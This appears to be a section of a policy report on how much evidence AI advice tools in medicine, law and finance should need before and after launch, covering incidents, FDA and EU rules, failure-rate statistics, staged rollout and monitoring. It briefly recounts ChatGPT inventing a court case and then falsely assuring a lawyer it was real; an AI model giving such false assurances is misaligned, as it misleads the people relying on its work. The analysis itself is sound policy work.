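Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) notes that people also take accounting and financial planning questions to chatbots. But the best-known regulatory cases in finance concern firms' claims about their own use of AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for making false claims of this kind. Neither case involved a customer who lost money by following a general-purpose model's advice.

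Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a reduced fare after his trip. The airline then refused to pay him the difference, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay him just over C$800. He could prove his loss because he had a screenshot and a written refusal, and the amount was fixed. The case is only partly relevant to high-stakes work, because it concerned an airline and it isn't clear what kind of software was involved.

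Bad investment advice rarely leaves such clear evidence. Suppose a chatbot steers a woman with $50,000 into a fund that charges 1.5% a year when a similar one charges 0.2%. If both funds grow by 5% a year before fees, she will have about $99,000 after 20 years, instead of about $128,000 in the cheaper fund. Because her money has nearly doubled, she won't notice that she is $28,000 worse off.

Even a loss that someone notices may never be linked to a model. A British saver who follows a chatbot's advice and pays too much into an ISA may hear from the tax authority, which has no reason to ask where the idea came from. He usually can't take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, because it deals with regulated firms and the company behind a general chatbot usually isn't one. A short list of financial incidents is therefore very weak evidence that chatbots give good financial advice.

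### The missing denominator

An incident can prove that a failure is possible and often shows how it happens. *Mata* showed that ChatGPT could generate a fictitious case and then false assurances that the case was real. Court records can't establish how often this happens because they don't include how many times people used a model for the same job.

Charlotin's database grew by about 650 decisions in the seven months to November, or roughly 1,100 a year. Kalish cites two studies that flagged AI writing in over 18% of filings by self-represented people. Suppose such people file one million documents a year in the courts that Charlotin covers, which is an invented figure. About 180,000 would then contain AI writing, and if each decision concerned one of them, the rate would be:

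**1,100 ÷ 180,000 = 0.6%, or about one filing in 160**

If they file ten million documents, the rate is one in 1,600. If judges also notice only one fabrication in ten, the rate returns to one in 160. The same database is consistent with all of these rates. The 18% figure is also uncertain because AI-writing detectors make mistakes, and Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* includes in its full title the caveat that proving it "is another matter".

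A rising number of cases also doesn't show that models are getting worse. If use doubled while the rate of fabrication fell by a third, the number of cases would still rise by a third. An experiment measures the rate much better, because the researchers know how many assignments the students completed.

In medicine, OpenAI has published how many people ask about health, more than 300 million a week, but nobody knows how many of them have been harmed. Among so many users, some will fall seriously ill soon after a chat whatever advice they got, and a few of their families will sue. Many others may follow bad advice, recover slowly and never learn that it was bad. Four lawsuits are therefore too little evidence to tell whether the product does great good overall or injures thousands of people.

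### What companies changed afterwards

These incidents are hard to connect with product changes. After the bromide report, OpenAI said its safety teams were training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, but it did not say the case was the reason for this work. OpenAI also retired GPT-4o, the model in both the Nelson and Winters suits, in February 2026, before either suit began, and gave low usage as the reason (International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuit as Texas Couple Alleges ChatGPT Role*).

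In August 2025, in a case that did not involve professional advice, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. A week later the company announced parental controls for ChatGPT. The timing suggests that a lawsuit can at least speed up a change, though OpenAI may already have been working on the controls.

Nippon also cites OpenAI's usage policy of 29 October 2025, which restricted tailored legal advice, to argue that OpenAI knew people were using ChatGPT for legal help and did nothing until then. The policy is poor evidence for this, because OpenAI had placed conditions since 2023 on businesses that offered tailored legal advice, and it said when the new wording came out that the model's behaviour had not changed. American courts also generally refuse to treat a later precaution as proof of earlier fault, because doing so might discourage companies from fixing problems.

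Regulators have had more success challenging companies' claims about their products than challenging the products themselves. The start-up DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. A settlement finalized in February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers, and it bars the company from claiming without evidence that its service performs like a real lawyer.

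Fabricated citations have probably had the widest influence, mostly on the people who buy and check legal tools. At least one company that builds on Claude now scores every model for invented quotations, and the Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, offers free tools for checking citations against court records. Both were possible because the failure was public, specific and easy to test for. The advice that Dela Torre allegedly received about her lawyer has none of these qualities, so a developer could leave that problem unfixed for years without a customer asking about it.

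## What evidence should be required before entry

In late 2026, a developer can still let a general assistant answer questions about illness, eviction or pensions without first showing a regulator how often the answers are wrong. The law requires evidence once a product falls into a regulated category, and whether it does depends heavily on how the company describes it.

### What the law asks for now

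In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress excluded software for health professionals that meets four conditions, which the FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG trace. It must work from medical information such as a lab result in a patient's record. It must support a professional's decision without directing it, and let the professional check the basis of each recommendation.

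Software that gives such recommendations to patients can't meet these conditions, so the FDA considers it a device. Read literally, that definition covers much of what ChatGPT tells people about their health. But the FDA often chooses not to enforce its rules on products it considers low risk. Becker's Hospital Review reports that in January 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the agency did not plan to regulate platforms that simply provide information, even if some of it was inaccurate. If products don't claim to be medical grade, he said in Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*, "let's let the market decide". Markets are bad at judging these products when most buyers can't recognise a wrong answer.

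The FDA also leaves alone low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle, under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026). It warns that a product covered by this policy has not thereby been shown to be safe or effective. In the two documents, the FDA gives pairs of examples in which a few words make the difference:

| Outside the FDA's active review | Inside it |
|---|---|
| Tracks sleep, work and exercise, which may help people live well with anxiety | Helps treat an anxiety disorder |
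| Estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, for a clinician to consider | Estimates the risk of an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain, for a clinician to review | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and proposes a diagnosis for review | Analyses the scan itself to produce the findings |

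The "24 hours" rule makes sense because a clinician in a hurry has less time to check a recommendation, and the FDA notes that people rely too much on automated advice when they have to act fast. The anxiety example is harder to defend, because the same tracker could be sold under either description. Deleting "treat an anxiety disorder" from the website doesn't make the software safer, and people with anxiety disorders will still buy it.

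Careful wording doesn't always keep a product out of review. The wellness policy excludes products whose interface refers to diagnostic thresholds, so it wouldn't cover an app that tells a woman her HbA1c of 6.8% is above the usual cut-off for diabetes. National Law Review describes an FDA letter about "medical grade" insights as a case where a company's claims moved a wellness product towards device status.

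OpenAI's statement in January that ChatGPT Health "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment" may have served a legal purpose as well as warning users. Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) that the statement isn't enough to keep the product from being a medical device, because the FDA can also consider a product's design and what its maker knows about its use. The eCFR's exception for known but unintended uses probably wouldn't help OpenAI, since it protects makers of authorised or exempt devices that health professionals put to other uses. But Martin and Peile also treat the failure to block medical questions as evidence of medical intent, and by that reasoning most search engines would be medical devices too.

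A company can also choose to go through review. In December 2025, the FDA cleared a product from the start-up UpDoc. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc calls it the first medical device in which a language model talks to patients. Innolitics describes the product as a conversation built around a fixed medical protocol, which is much easier to test than a chatbot that answers any question.

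The EU's AI Act also begins with what the supplier says a system is for. Suppliers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must manage risks and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure. A company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the supplier's duties. CEE Legal Matters puts the maximum fine for breaching them at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

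The American bank regulators' guidance on model risk is not binding and excludes generative AI, but older laws still apply to how a bank uses a model. For example, a lender must give a rejected applicant the main reasons for the decision, whatever software it used.

Laws against unlicensed practice restrict who may give advice, regardless of its quality. Even a model that never made a mistake would have no licence, and most places have no exam it could sit to get one. The laws vary widely. In England anyone may give general legal advice, and only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, require authorisation. American states license doctors while the FDA regulates devices, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over a device that can do a doctor's work.

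### What a clean test can rule out

None of these rules sets a maximum failure rate, so a company that wants one has to choose its own. It also needs to know how many cases it must test to show that its model stays within that limit.

Suppose testers put n cases to a model and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

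**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The last column below applies the bound to ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users, assuming each asks one question like those in the test.

| Cases with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures among 300 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 9 million |
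| 5,000 | 0.06% | 180,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | 3,000 |

A model that passes all 5,000 test cases could still fail as many as 180,000 times a week in use. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but a test of that size can't establish this. If testers find a single failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, where n is the number of cases, and they need about 474,000 cases instead of 300,000 to bring it down to 1 in 100,000.

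The calculation rests on assumptions that often fail in real tests. One is that the test cases resemble those the model will receive in use. If one health user in a thousand has an emergency, 5,000 randomly chosen questions will include about five emergencies. Getting all five right is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 45%. Testers should therefore seek out dangerous cases deliberately. If the model handled 5,000 emergencies without a miss, the upper bound on its miss rate would fall to 0.06%, or about 180 of the 300,000 people who would have an emergency in a given week.

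The cases must also be independent. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. On each of the 15 most dangerous questions, between 53% and 97% of the models chose an answer that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm. When errors cluster like this, a test's result depends heavily on whether it includes the hard questions, and rewording the easy ones adds little evidence. If 5,000 cases were really 250 patients described in 20 ways each, the bound could be as weak as 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%, which would allow for 3.6 million failures.

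The formula also assumes that graders notice every failure. If they catch only 80%, the bound for 5,000 cases rises from 0.06% to 0.075%, or 225,000 people. This increase is modest, so imperfect graders distort the bound less than unrepresentative cases do.

Finally, the company has to sell the same product it tested. In the radiology study, the way researchers supplied information to the models explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, while the model family explained only 8%. Letting models research a question in several steps, instead of one, raised average accuracy from 76.0% to 78.1% but also raised high-risk errors from 9.6% to 10.3%. A company that adds a search tool to a well-tested model can't assume the old failure rate still applies, even if the answers seem better.

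The leading developers could afford to test 300,000 cases. If physicians spent five minutes on each, the work would take 25,000 hours and cost $3.75 million at $150 an hour, very little compared with what these developers spend on computing. Finding 300,000 different patients whose correct treatment is known would be much harder.

### Comparing the model with the alternative

Few clinics could show that their doctors miss fewer than one emergency in 100,000. A regulator that required a model to show this might keep out one that is better than anything its users have. A fairer rule would be to offer a model to a group of people for a given task if, even on a pessimistic reading of the evidence, it prevents more harm than it adds compared with what they would otherwise do.

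In an example with invented numbers, 10,000 people have a worrying symptom, and 200 of them need care within a day. The model gives the right advice to 90% of the 200. When its advice differs from what people had planned to do, half of them follow it. The model also causes 200 needless visits, and every 100 needless visits count as much as one serious case that goes without timely care.

| Per 10,000 people | Have a doctor | Have no regular doctor |
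|---|---|---|
| Serious cases that would get timely care without the model | 190 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| Sent to care when they would have stayed at home | +4.5 | +54 |
| Kept from care they would have sought | −9.5 | −4 |
| Needless visits, converted to serious cases | −2 | −2 |
| **Net effect** | **−7** | **+48** |

A model helps people if it is right more often than they would be on their own, assuming they are as likely to follow bad advice as good and leaving aside needless visits. A model that is right 90% of the time therefore helps a group that would be right 40% of the time without it, but harms a group that would be right 95% of the time. The same reasoning applies to tenants with and without a lawyer.

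Suppose the 90% came from a test in which the model got 45 of 50 serious cases right. The true figure could then be as low as about 80%. At 80%, the net effect would be −17 for people with a doctor and +38 for those without, so there would still be a case for offering the model to people without a doctor.

The company might also help people who have a doctor without improving the model's judgement. If it could get users to keep appointments they had planned, so that wrong reassurance kept only one in ten of them at home, the net effect for that group would rise from −7 to slightly above zero. A standard warning might not achieve this, so the company would have to test the product on people and see what they did.

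A serious weakness of this rule is that it can excuse a bad product for people who have nothing better. With these numbers, a model that was right only 45% of the time would still pass for people without a doctor, with a net effect of +3. The comparison should therefore include other services that could be provided for similar money, such as a telephone line staffed by nurses. A minimum standard should also apply to everyone.

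### Independent tests before launch

The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 contains the most detailed proposal for testing before launch. The agency is considering an approach "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed", quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). The approach draws on academic work, including a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel. According to Eglovitch, such schemes consist of exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

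Innolitics lists ten areas that the FDA might test, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and giving consistent answers to reworded questions. Refusing too much would count as a failure. Companies would choose their methods and pass marks in advance. Graders, including AI models, would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer. OpenAI usually has its own model grade its own benchmark, which would not meet that standard.

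A model needs a longer exam than a doctor does because its failures are less predictable than a person's.

The FDA has not decided whom to compare a model with. It mentions a panel of qualified clinicians or a "median clinician in practice". If the panel is right in 95 of 100 cases and the median clinician in 80, a model that is right in 85 would do worse than the panel but better than the median clinician. For a product that clinicians will use, the median clinician working without it seems the more useful comparison. Neither comparison fits a patient who can't see a clinician at all.

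According to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, the FDA suggests that evidence should increase with risk but does not say how much it would expect at each level. The FDA's paper also does not settle which software functions are devices. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away, and notes that the FDA's work on earlier kinds of AI device began with a discussion paper in 2019 and took years to produce the main guidance.

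*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) describes groups of healthcare providers who want the makers to be responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. The providers are right about a product's general failure rate, which no single clinic could measure. But the makers can't know how often a particular hospital's staff catch a mistake, so the hospital has to measure that.

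The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools. In the invented example, if a million people without a regular doctor had such a symptom while the company waited, the delay would deprive 4,800 serious cases of timely care. But if the model were right only 30% of the time, launching it would leave 1,200 more serious cases without timely care than waiting would.

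The delay argument is stronger against long trials than against independent tests. Spending five minutes on each of 5,000 cases would take about 417 hours, or just over a working week for ten physicians. Preparing the cases would take longer, but an independent body could do that before the model existed and keep the cases secret until the test.

### Trials, and models that change

After testing, the FDA would want some confirmation from clinical settings. Innolitics describes five methods, in order of increasing rigour:

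1. The company runs the product on records of real patients from the past.
2. The product runs silently on current cases, and the clinicians treating those patients never see its output. This is called shadow deployment.
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge the product's work on real cases.
5. Researchers follow patients forward in time, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The FDA says this "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case". That is sensible, because the Penda trial's senior author estimated that detecting a meaningful effect on recovery would take about 139,000 people, and few companies could run such a trial for every product. Process measures can be enough for a program that drafts notes for a doctor. The case for an outcome trial is much stronger when a patient acts on a program's advice without a doctor's review, because no one else is likely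 to catch a mistake.

Some outcome trials can be small and quick. One example is a trial of the app that suggested a higher dose of levothyroxine for a woman with a high TSH. Doctors usually repeat that blood test six to eight weeks after changing the dose, so the trial could compare how many patients were back in the normal range with the app and with ordinary care. If 70% reached it with the app and 60% with ordinary care, about 700 people would be enough for a good chance of detecting the difference. The company would need a much larger set of cases to show that the app never causes a dangerous overdose.

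Some of a trial's findings may outlast the model it tested, as Penda's experience with ignored warnings suggests. Companies can still object that they will replace the model before the trial ends, and this evaluation lag is a real problem. The FDA recognised its cause when agency advisers were considering digital mental health devices, writing that products such as AI therapists rely on foundation models that "are intended to change rapidly over time".

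The company could test each new model on the same cases as the old one and switch only if the new one did at least as well. American law already allows something similar. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and Covington dates the first such plans to 2020. A model that passes these cases might still fail on others, so it should run in shadow for a while before patients see its answers.

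This only works if the company knows the model has changed. A start-up that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic may not control when the model changes. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate fixed versions and advance notice of changes, and has suggested rerunning a set of test cases every night to catch unannounced changes.

The FDA has also suggested a confidential file in which a model's developer could describe its training data, known failures in healthcare and promises to give notice of updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission, but it would not authorise the model for any use. The file would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. Notice of changes should probably be compulsory for any model inside a medical product, because even a thorough evaluation of one model provides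 little evidence about the model that replaces it.

### Staged entry

In staged entry, the company starts with close supervision and reduces it as evidence accumulates. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the Partnership on AI, a group of companies, academics and civil society organizations, recommends that developers have rules for staged rollouts and for deciding when not to release a model. It leaves the size of each stage to the developer.

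The 3 ÷ n rule can help set the number of supervised cases. If a clinic will accept at most one dangerous error in 1,000 unsupervised decisions, it needs 3,000 supervised decisions without a dangerous error before it stops checking every decision. If it wants the same assurance for each of ten kinds of drug, it needs 30,000. Utah's first stage, with 250 cases by one account, is far below both numbers. A regulator should decide what failure rate it can accept and use that to work out how long supervision must last, instead of picking a round number of cases.

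The supervisor also has to be able to notice failures. A doctor who sees the model's answer first may approve a mistake, and the clinic will then count it as a success. In the early stages, at least some reviewers should make their own decision before they see the model's answer. This takes longer, but it measures both the model's error rate and how much reviewers defer to it.

The FDA has begun to accept data from patients' real-world use of a product in place of some of the evidence it would otherwise require before launch. In its TEMPO pilot, companies can collect such data while exempt from premarket authorisation, according to MedTech Dive. This could be reasonable for a product that clinicians supervise closely. It is riskier for one that patients use alone, because the company may never hear from people the product has harmed.

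A harder objection is that releasing one product in stages does little to limit use, since people were already asking ordinary ChatGPT about their health. If it had refused to answer, many would have turned to a search engine or another company's model, and some would have got worse advice.

This objection is right about what people do, but it supports dividing the evidence differently, not dropping the requirement. A developer can't stop people from asking a new general-purpose model about chest pain, so it should test the model on common and dangerous questions before any release. The test should compare the model's answers with refusing to answer and with the answers of the model it will replace. If the new model misses more strokes than the old one, the company can keep using the old one for those questions until it fixes the problem.

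The company controls whether the model reads medical records, recommends doses or sends prescriptions to a pharmacy. The model can't do these things in an ordinary chat unless the company allows it, so the company can't justify them by pointing to existing use. It should introduce these features in stages.

### Readiness of the workplace

A good model can still fail in a clinic with out-of-date records, or in a law firm whose lawyers have no time to check its work. Some organisations therefore assess the workplace and its procedures as well as the model. The Coalition for Health AI, a group of hospitals, technology companies and others, has published a standard form on which suppliers describe a product's intended use, known risks and test results. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, runs a programme called AI Live Testing, in which firms can try out AI with its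 support.

Neither the form nor the programme sets a minimum standard that a product must meet. The form is useful because a hospital can compare two completed copies and see, for example, that one supplier never tested its product on children, but each supplier still chooses what evidence to include.

Coglianese and Crum give a theoretical reason for focusing on procedures. They think fixed technical rules suit general-purpose models badly because the models have so many uses, and that performance standards would be hard to monitor and enforce. They prefer "management-based regulation", which requires firms to identify their own risks and plan how to control them. This approach has worked in other industries with varied hazards, but they stress that regulators would need enough money and expert staff to make it work with AI.

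Their argument is persuasive for a general assistant, but less so for a narrow product. Although nobody can write a performance standard for everything Claude might do in a bank, a bank can write one for an agent that checks customers' identity documents, such as how many forged passports it may miss in 10,000. If regulators asked only for a plan, a bank could describe its human review very well without finding out whether the reviewers catch anything.

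A readiness assessment should measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. Before a law firm uses a model to review contracts, it could insert a known mistake into each of 200 drafts and count how many its lawyers catch at their normal pace. If they catch 150, and the model makes a serious mistake in one draft in 50, about one contract in 200 would reach a client with a serious mistake. The firm could compare that with its error rate before it used the model. It should repeat the test after a few months, when the lawyers have grown used to good drafts.

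Financial firms would need a different test for personal advice. A bank could invent customers with missing or contradictory details, such as a widow who forgets to mention a loan, and see whether the product asks about those details before it recommends an investment. This would catch some unsuitable advice years before a loss could reveal it, but it would not show whether real customers end up better off.

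### Monitoring and the duty to withdraw

The FDA is asking whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" if a company monitors its product more closely after launch. Innolitics welcomes the idea and has argued since 2024 for replacing some of the evidence required before launch with closer monitoring afterwards. It sells testing and regulatory services to device companies, and it says the change would save them money. Its better argument is that a study before launch covers one version of a product with one group of patients, while monitoring continues as both change.

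However, monitoring needs as many cases as testing does. By the same arithmetic, a company has to review about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000. Suppose a company with 300 million weekly users reviews 1,000 conversations a week, and a faulty update causes one such failure a week for every 1,000 users. The company would need three weeks to be fairly sure of seeing one, and by then the update would have caused about 900,000 failures. For a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations, it would need almost six years at the same rate of review.

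A company could do better by reviewing mostly conversations that mention chest pain, pregnancy or a change of dose. It could also rerun its test cases after every update, which might expose the fault before it reached most users. But reviewers will still miss mistakes that depend on facts the user never typed. To find those, the company could ask consenting users two weeks later what happened, and pay an independent group to investigate the worst outcomes.

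Evidence protects people only if the company acts on it. Partnership on AI recommends that developers respond to problems after release and consider retiring a model if necessary. That leaves the decision to a company that may lose money by withdrawing its product. A stronger rule would make the company commit, before launch, to specific conditions for withdrawing or restricting the model. For example, a company might agree to switch off dose recommendations if reviewers confirmed more than two dangerous ones in any 10,000, and to restore them only after an independent test.

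Withdrawing a product can also do harm, especially if patients have come to depend on it or a clinic has cut the staff who used to do the work. The company should therefore withdraw only what the fault affects. For example, it could stop an app from suggesting doses but still let it explain what a TSH test measures. The clinic should keep enough trained people to take over.

Developers can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, and Partnership on AI notes that they can't shut down systems others have built with it. The developer of a downloadable model therefore can't fully accept a deal that allows weaker evidence before launch in return for monitoring afterwards. The developer can still warn users and publish a corrected version, but a hospital that runs the old one on its own computers may never install the new one.
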